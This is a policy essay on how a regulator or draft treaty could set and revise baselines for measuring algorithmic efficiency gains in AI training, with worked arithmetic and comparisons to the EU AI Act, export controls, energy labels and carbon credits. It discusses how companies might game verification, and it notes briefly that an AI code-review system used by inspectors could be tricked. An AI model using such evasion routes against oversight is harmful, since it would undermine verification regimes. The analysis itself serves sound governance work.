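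Companies would also want to overstate the efficiency of their recipes. If A declared 3.6 when the true figure was 3.0, it could reach 4.5, a true gain of 1.5, without crossing the threshold. The regulator could catch this by training a model with the declared recipe, although for a model like Astra it would also need the synthetic data.

Other tactics don't require a false statement. A company could rush to finish its improvements before the regulator sets the baseline. It could also submit its most efficient recipe, perhaps one for a small model with a large teacher, as the reference for everything it trains. Mertens and colleagues found a spread within companies, so the rule would have to specify a separate baseline for each size and type of model.

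### Sealed recipes lodged with the regulator

If every company gave the regulator its recipe in confidence, the regulator could measure each new method against the best recipe anywhere. It could then distinguish B's copying from an advance at the frontier, and it would treat the same method the same way at both companies. The university's work would also be lawful, since it remains far behind A's.

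This rule gives companies a reason to understate their recipes, which is harder to detect than overstatement. A training run can show that a recipe performs as declared, but not that the company has nothing better. Suppose A files an old recipe with an efficiency of 2.0 while still using one at 3.0. B's copy now has a measured gain of 1.5, so the regulator restricts it and A keeps its lead. The understatement would hurt A only if A submitted its next method, which would have a measured gain of 1.65.

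Scher discusses two measures that could help. Companies could keep a cryptographically signed ledger of their code for later audit, and outside evaluators could test finished models for unexplained gains in capability. Such tests would give inspectors only a reason to investigate further, because nobody can yet reliably predict a model's abilities from its compute, data and algorithms.

A leak would be worse than a false declaration. If A's recipe got out, B's efficiency would double and that of anyone using the public recipe would triple. Tripling equals a year of progress at the historical rate cited for the draft treaty, and it would make an unmonitored run of just under 10²² operations as effective as one of almost 3 × 10²² using the public recipe. Trillions of tokens of training data are hard to smuggle out of a building, but as Scher points out, algorithmic secrets are often small pieces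 of knowledge, and an inspector could remember one.

Companies could also learn about their rivals from the regulator's rulings. If B doubled its efficiency and the regulator still found no advance at the frontier, B would learn that a rival already had something at least nearly as good. Epoch AI describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which companies put more effort into reproducing a breakthrough once they know someone has achieved it. B could submit a series of variants to find out how far ahead A is. The regulator could limit the number of submissions and withhold the measured gains, but it couldn't hide everything a ruling implies.

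Each company could keep its recipes on site instead of in a central store and give the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of them, so that the regulator could detect any later change. Inspectors, who would have access to training code under the draft treaty, could run the comparisons there and report only how many operations each recipe needed. Scher also describes automated code review that would report possible violations without showing proprietary details to human inspectors. Someone would still have to make sure that the review happened every time and that nobody could trick the AI system doing it.

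METR has already worked under a voluntary arrangement of this kind. In 2026 it spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) notes that the company shared a private version of the risk report and other confidential data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the main finding as a rough doubling in the pace at which Anthropic's models improve on well-defined tasks. The estimated multiplier ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. It compares Anthropic with its own past, so it doesn't show how far the company's recipe is ahead of public ones.

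METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, but METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

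A regulator could likewise publish its rulings and keep the evidence confidential. But METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and it found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's conclusions also had no legal force. If a regulator restricted B's method because it beat A's sealed recipe by more than 1.25, B couldn't check whether the regulator had tuned A's recipe properly.

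## How laws and draft treaties fix and revise reference points

A company could more easily check a ruling based on a list of permitted methods than one based on a comparison with a rival's sealed recipe. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has such a list for medium-sized training runs. The procedure for changing the list matters as much as its contents, because any reference point for AI research goes out of date.

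### The technique whitelist

Under the draft, an agency called the Coalition Technical Body would run the treaty from day to day and maintain an "AI Technique Whitelist". Training runs above 10²² operations could use only the methods on this list. Nobody would inspect smaller runs, although Article VIII would still restrict the research behind them.

Before starting a run above 10²² operations, a country would give the agency all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would check the code against the whitelist, and the run could begin only after both sides had approved it in writing. The agency would also approve in advance a set of small changes engineers could make during the run.

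The draft's definition of a method covers architectures, optimizers, tokenizers, data selection, data generation, training algorithms and ways of dividing work among chips, but doesn't mention hyperparameters. It includes post-training but excludes prompting and anything else that leaves a model's parameters unchanged.

The draft doesn't specify how a method gets onto the list. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a companion piece from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests using the date the treaty takes effect as a cutoff. Monitored runs could use any algorithm that existed before then, and inspectors would flag anything developed later.

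### A date or a measured gain

The table compares a date-based whitelist with a gain threshold of 1.25. The gains are illustrative.

| Method | Date-based whitelist | Gain threshold of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| New optimizer with a gain of 1.02 | Not allowed | Lawful |
| New optimizer with a gain of 1.4 | Not allowed | Restricted |
| Old optimizer, retuned for a gain of 2.0 | Allowed | Restricted, unless the baseline includes the search that finds the new settings |
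| Old mixture-of-experts design with a gain of 2.0 over a dense model | Allowed | Restricted if the only baseline is dense |

The date is clearer when a method is already public, because an inspector can look up when a paper or a piece of code appeared without training a model, choosing a benchmark or arguing about learning rates. It is less clear for variants such as HyMUON, because an inspector would have to decide whether HyMUON is a new method or a version of Muon. Under a gain threshold, the inspector would instead decide based on HyMUON's small advantage over the best-tuned Muon.

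A date-based list is also much broader. Many of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue save time without reducing the number of operations. If someone invented a similar technique after the treaty took effect, monitored runs couldn't use it until the agency added it to the list. MIRI describes any later algorithm as a violation of the research restrictions, but Article VIII covers a new training method only if it brings a significant or dramatic improvement. Under the draft itself, a team could lawfully invent a minor method but not be allowed to use it in a monitored run.

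The whitelist's main weakness is that it doesn't limit how old methods are tuned, because AdamW counts as the same method at any learning rate. The agency could list permitted ranges for each setting, but these would have to vary with model size and the amount of data, so the agency would end up writing something close to a baseline recipe.

A secret method, such as an unpublished optimizer, would pass the date test if a company had been using it before the treaty. But listing it publicly would reveal it to competitors, and leaving it out would force the company to give up something it had used lawfully. The agency could keep confidential entries, but they would carry the same risk of leaks as sealed recipes.

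A cutoff date also gives companies a reason to speed up their research before it arrives. MIRI imagines the treaty taking effect one to two years after the proposal. If efficiency tripled each year, a run of 10²⁴ operations using methods listed after two years would be as effective as a run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations at the time of the proposal. MIRI calls its thresholds a gamble that 10²⁴ operations with pre-treaty methods and data would not be enough to train a superintelligence.

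### What code review could catch

Scher's June 2026 paper on verification explains why checking the code of monitored runs could work even if some research stays hidden. A team could develop a forbidden method on a small secret cluster, but to get much benefit from it, the team would probably want to train a large model. Under the treaty, inspectors would check nearly all large clusters, so they could still catch the method when someone tried to use it there.

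The check doesn't catch a team whose secret cluster is big enough for the final training run, because that team never has to submit any code. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem for verification, especially once AI systems can do most of the research themselves, so that a covert project needs chips but few people.

Reviewing data would be harder than reviewing code. Scher notes that an agreement may struggle to define an improvement in data, and suggests alternatives such as limits on how much AI-generated text a developer may use or which models may generate it. These limits are easier to state than a gain threshold, but they would not cover a better filter for ordinary web pages, such as the one used to build DCLM-Baseline.

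Scher takes no position on what to restrict, so the paper doesn't settle whether to use a date or a measured gain. Code review works better with a date-based list, because a program can compare code with known methods but can't determine a compute-equivalent gain from the code alone. With a gain threshold, code review could still identify unfamiliar methods for inspectors to test.

### Who could change the rules

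The draft makes the Technical Body responsible for day-to-day revisions. Its Director-General proposes changes to technical definitions and safeguards, and its Research Controls division can revise the boundary of restricted research when conditions change or when a researcher, organization or government asks. The clause on ordinary proposals lists Articles IV to VII, IX and X but omits Article VIII, probably by mistake, since Article VIII refers back to the same procedure.

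An Executive Council would sit above the agency, with the United States and China as its first members. Either country could veto any agency decision, and the Council could act on its own initiative only if its members agreed.

If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundary of restricted research. The change would last thirty days and would need the Council's approval to continue. The draft doesn't specify whether the Director-General could issue the same change again if the Council failed to agree.

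The emergency clause doesn't mention the whitelist, so the Director-General would have no explicit power to immediately remove a listed method that turned out to be far more powerful in large runs than expected. This gap matters little in practice, because either country's inspectors could refuse to approve a run that used the method, and the agency could pause a run in progress if monitoring showed worrying capabilities.

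A baseline recipe would presumably count as part of the boundary of restricted research, so either country could veto an update. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the treaty against short-term pressure to weaken it. But as ordinary practice improves, more of it exceeds a threshold based on an old baseline, so one country could tighten the limit for everyone by blocking updates. The treaty could avoid this by having scheduled updates take effect unless both countries object.

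The draft also requires a review conference every three years, open to all parties. Baselines in the speed contests last much less time than that, so the agency would have to make routine updates. It would at least be well informed, because it would receive the code for every monitored run and could test the finished models.

### The arithmetic of revision

Suppose the gain threshold is 1.25 and researchers improve the best lawful recipe by a factor of 1.2 each year. A regulator that re-baselines annually compares each year's recipe with the previous year's, while one that freezes the baseline compares it with the original.

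| Year | Gain with annual re-baselining | Gain over the frozen baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20, lawful | 1.20, lawful |
| 2 | 1.20, lawful | 1.44, restricted |
| 3 | 1.20, lawful | 1.73, restricted |
| 4 | 1.20, lawful | 2.07, restricted |
| 5 | 1.20, lawful | 2.49, restricted |

With annual updates, every step is lawful, and after five years the recipe is 1.2⁵ = 2.49 times as efficient. With a frozen baseline, the second step is unlawful. The last column shows the later recipes' measured gains if researchers continued anyway.

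The frequency of updates therefore limits progress as much as the threshold does. If the regulator compares complete recipes and replaces the baseline at regular intervals, the largest lawful gain is 1.25ⁿ, where n is the number of periods between updates. Over five years, that gives:

| Baseline replaced | Periods in five years | Largest lawful gain |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1.25 |
| Every three years | 2 | 1.56 |
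| Every year | 5 | 3.05 |
| Twice a year | 10 | 9.31 |

These limits hold only if the regulator tests the combined effect of all changes since the last update. If it tested each method separately, a company could add any number of small gains between updates.

The regulator could offset lawful gains by lowering the compute cap. Each time it accepted a baseline 1.2 times as efficient, it would divide the cap by 1.2. After five yearly updates, the cap would have fallen from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²³ operations, and the largest legal run would produce a model about as capable as before. The same adjustment would lower the monitoring threshold from 10²² to about 4 × 10²¹ operations, which sixteen H100s could reach in about three days instead of a week, so inspectors would have to find smaller clusters. The regulator would also need to measure gains near the cap, because a scale-dependent method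 could have a very different gain in a small test.

### How a restricted project becomes lawful

Re-baselining can change a project's legal status even if nobody touches its code. Suppose the old baseline needs 10²² operations to reach the target loss and a project needs 7.7 × 10²¹. Its gain is 1.3, so the rule restricts it. A year later, the regulator adopts a better baseline that already includes part of the same saving and needs only 9.1 × 10²¹ operations. If adding the project's method to this baseline still brings the requirement down to 7.7 × 10²¹, the gain is

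9.1 × 10²¹ ÷ (7.7 × 10²¹) ≈ 1.18,

and the project is lawful. The new baseline would have to include only about 4 percent of savings that overlap with the project's, because 1.3 ÷ 1.04 = 1.25.

The result is different if the baseline improves for an unrelated reason. If cleaner data reduced the baseline's requirement to 9.1 × 10²¹ and the project's method worked just as well on the new data, the method's gain would still be 1.3. Dividing the old gain by the baseline's improvement would give the wrong answer, so the regulator has to add the method to the new baseline and run the test again.

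Updating the baseline can also restrict a previously lawful method if the method works better on the new baseline, as extra normalization did on a newer design in Chen's experiments. Researchers already using the method would then be breaking the law.

Companies could exploit the schedule by dividing an advance into smaller ones. A method with a gain of 1.3 might consist of two changes worth 1.14 each. A company could submit one, wait for the regulator to include it in the baseline, and then submit the other. This wouldn't work for a method whose parts only help when combined, but many published recipes are collections of small changes.

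### Frozen, scheduled and paired baselines

A frozen baseline best suits a short halt meant to keep capabilities where they are. Everyone knows the reference in advance, and companies can't lobby for a more convenient one. The total lawful gain never exceeds 1.25. But even modest progress uses up that allowance, and then the regulator has to choose between restricting ordinary engineering and ignoring its own rule. Freezing works best if the regulator has already tuned the recipe thoroughly and the research restrictions keep common practice close to it.

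Scheduled revision suits a policy of slowing AI down. If the regulator accepts that efficiency will rise by 20 percent a year and mainly wants to prevent sudden jumps, annual updates with a threshold of 1.25 roughly achieve this. They also keep the test relevant to the recipes people use. However, lawful gains in each period can add up to a large advance, so scheduled revision is poorly suited to a halt lasting decades unless the compute cap also falls.

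For a long halt, the regulator could keep both an original baseline and a current one, using the current baseline to limit the gain from each update and the original to limit the total. Suppose each update may bring a gain of at most a factor of 1.25, and the total may not exceed a factor of 2. If each yearly update brings a gain of 1.2, the first three are lawful and bring the total to 1.73. The fourth would raise it to 2.07, so the regulator would block it.

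A total limit creates a rationing problem. In the fourth year, only a factor of about 1.16 would be left, and the regulator would have to decide who could use it. If the first applicant got it, companies would rush to submit small improvements before their rivals. A treaty between governments would also need to settle what happens if one country's researchers use up most of the allowance.

The original baseline would also become harder to use. The regulator would have to preserve its code and data, and old benchmarks might become so easy that they no longer distinguish between good models. The regulator could avoid rerunning the original baseline by multiplying the gains recorded at each update, but small errors would accumulate. If five recorded gains were each 7 percent too high, their product would be 40 percent too high. Occasionally comparing the first and latest recipes directly would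 reveal the error.

### Notice and work already under way

Companies need some warning before a baseline changes. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the European Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues, estimates that training runs typically take two to six months. It recommends that regulators publish forecasts of future thresholds so developers can plan, and would allow changes during a project only in extraordinary circumstances. (The study shares its title and one author with Heim and Koessler's paper.)

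The draft treaty sets no notice period for changes to the research boundary, although it requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips and 12 months' notice before a country withdraws. An emergency change could therefore take effect partway through a run. The power to make emergency changes without notice is reasonable in a treaty about extinction risk, but routine updates can be announced in advance.

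Giving notice of an update also has a drawback, because companies can change their plans in response. They will delay a project if they expect the update to make it lawful, and hurry to finish one if they expect the update to restrict it. Erben and colleagues warn that developers could time their projects around predictable review dates and disclose information strategically to influence the result.

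A compromise would be to judge a registered project by the baseline in force when it began, for a limited time such as six months. The registration would have to cover a particular version of the code, or companies would register vague projects just before each update. Using the project's method in a larger run could still require a test against the current baseline. Pre-registration is one of the 28 verification measures in Scher's catalogue.

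The EU AI Act, which lawmakers amended in 2026, offers a simple example of such a transition. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October, shows that certain providers of content-generating systems got extra time, until 2 December, to meet a transparency rule for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026.

Extra time works for a product because its maker can change it, but researchers can't forget a method they found lawfully. The draft treaty would have countries set up secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries, and these channels could also handle methods that became restricted after an update. Restricting a method that had already been published would do little to stop secret projects from using it, though inspectors could still keep it out of large monitored runs.

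### The EU's compute threshold

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report major incidents. *Article 51*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires the Commission to amend this threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but sets no date or formula for doing so.

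Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations because they expected the existing one to cover too many older models. Their projections for the number of models above 10²⁵ by August 2026 were extremely uncertain. Across all their forecast dates, the projections ranged from 25 to 2,007. Frontier training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase would have kept pace for only about a year and a half.

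LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. On 27 July, about two years after the Act entered into force, the threshold was still 10²⁵, even though the Act allows it to be adjusted.

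Revising a threshold is difficult partly because there are reasons both to lower it and to raise it. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But a regulator with limited staff may need to raise it to concentrate on the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues suggest reviews twice a year in their summary, but in their detailed analysis they lean toward continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. They also consider an automatic rule that would keep the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, but warn that leading companies could influence it by choosing what to disclose. An automatic rule that adopted the best public recipe as the baseline would have the same weakness.

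Late technical work can delay a legal timetable too. European Parliament Research reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for standards on high-risk AI systems, and that the delay was one reason lawmakers postponed the rules. A regulator might not finish tuning a new baseline on time, so the law should specify whether the old one stays in force.

Changing the EU AI Act's threshold differs from replacing a baseline recipe because it doesn't change the amount of compute used to train any model. The Commission could replace 10²⁵ with 10²⁶ without running an experiment, and every developer would immediately know which of its models exceeded the new threshold. Replacing a baseline changes each method's measured gain by a different amount. The consequences also differ, since a model above the EU threshold remains legal but brings extra duties for its developer.

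The Act lets the Commission classify a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold. A similar power would still work well for a research regulator, which could apply it to a method that measured 1.2 in small tests but seemed likely to gain much more at scale.

### US export limits on computers

The United States has a longer record of revising a technical limit. During the 1990s it required licenses to export powerful computers to countries such as China and Russia, and measured performance in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In 1996 the limit for civilian customers in those countries was 7,000 MTOPS. Several increases raised it to 190,000 by 2002, equivalent to doubling about every 15 months.

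Computers were improving so quickly that a fixed limit would soon have covered ordinary business machines. A 1997 law required the president to justify to Congress any increase in a related notification threshold and to wait 180 days before it took effect. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000. Between July 1999 and January 2001, the Clinton administration announced four increases in the licensing limits.

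Frequent revisions to the limit didn't fix the flaws in the measure itself. In December 2000, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, called the system ineffective, partly because buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into a powerful cluster. A company could similarly divide a large research gain into several lawful ones. In 2002, the auditors called the administration's justification for the increase to 190,000 MTOPS insufficient. The government replaced MTOPS with another performance measure in 2006, so the old and new limits were no longer directly comparable.

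Export officials could accept that ordinary computers would keep improving, because they only wanted to keep the most powerful machines from certain buyers, and there was little point in controlling a computer those buyers could get elsewhere. A halt on AI research aims to stop the improvement itself. If a regulator raised its baseline whenever common practice improved, the new baseline would include the improvements the halt had failed to prevent. The export limit was also much easier to apply, because a manufacturer could calculate a computer's MTOPS from its specifications without tuning anything.

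### Energy labels

By the late 2010s, many household appliances sold in the EU had reached the top classes of the energy label, and manufacturers were competing over A+, A++ and A+++. In March 2021 the EU returned to a scale from A to G for refrigerators, washing machines, dishwashers and televisions, so a refrigerator rated A+++ could drop to C or lower without using any more electricity.

To make the new scale last, EU regulators aimed to leave class A empty at first, so that products had room to improve. The law also requires the Commission to review the scale when it expects further technical progress and estimates that either 30 percent of products sold are in class A or 50 percent are in classes A and B. A research regulator could use a similar trigger instead of a fixed date. For example, it could update the baseline when a third of monitored runs used recipes more than 1.1 times as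 efficient as the baseline. If developers stopped improving their recipes, the baseline would stay in place.

For four months before the change, manufacturers supplied both the old and new labels with affected products, and shops then had 14 working days to replace the labels on display. A regulator could likewise publish each method's gain over both the old and new baselines for a few months before the new baseline took legal effect.

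For some appliances the EU changed the test method along with the scale, so shoppers couldn't convert an old class into a new one. As with MLPerf's retired tasks, this does little harm when people mostly compare products on sale at the same time, but a research regulator would need a way to convert between old and new.

A baseline recipe also can't have an empty top class, like an efficiency class that no refrigerator has reached yet, because regulators can't run a training recipe that nobody has invented. They could leave room for progress by raising the gain threshold, or remove some of the easy gains by tuning the recipe with AI agents first. A measured gain above the threshold could also end a research project, whereas a poor energy label only discourages buyers.

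### Carbon credits

Carbon crediting comes closest to re-baselining, because the baseline directly determines the measured result. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, a project earned credits for the difference between its emissions and the estimated emissions without it. Most developers could choose either a single ten-year crediting period or a seven-year period renewable twice. At each renewal, they had to reassess the baseline and update it if necessary.

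Suppose a wind farm replaces electricity that would have produced 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. After seven years, the local grid has become cleaner, and the same electricity would produce only 80,000 tonnes. The wind farm hasn't changed, but it now earns a fifth fewer credits. Likewise, a training method's measured gain shrinks when the baseline improves.

Each project has its own crediting period, so its developer knows which baseline applies and when it will change. This supports judging a research project by the baseline in force when it registered. But seven years would be far too long for AI, and even carbon regulators have moved to shorter periods. Under the Paris Agreement's successor mechanism, most projects can choose either five years, renewable twice, or a single period of ten years.

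A carbon developer earns more credits from a high-emissions baseline and loses money when regulators update it, so carbon regulators have had to worry about baselines that stay too generous. An AI company subject to a gain threshold would instead want a strong baseline and frequent updates, because both would make its measured gains smaller. Regulators of AI research should therefore expect pressure to revise the baseline too often.

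A carbon baseline also describes something that never happened, so nobody can measure it directly. Disputes over a baseline training recipe are easier to settle because a regulator can train a model with the recipe and check the result. But a research regulator's mistakes are harder to correct, because it can't withdraw a method once other laboratories have learned it. A carbon regulator that finds an error in a baseline can issue fewer credits in the next period.
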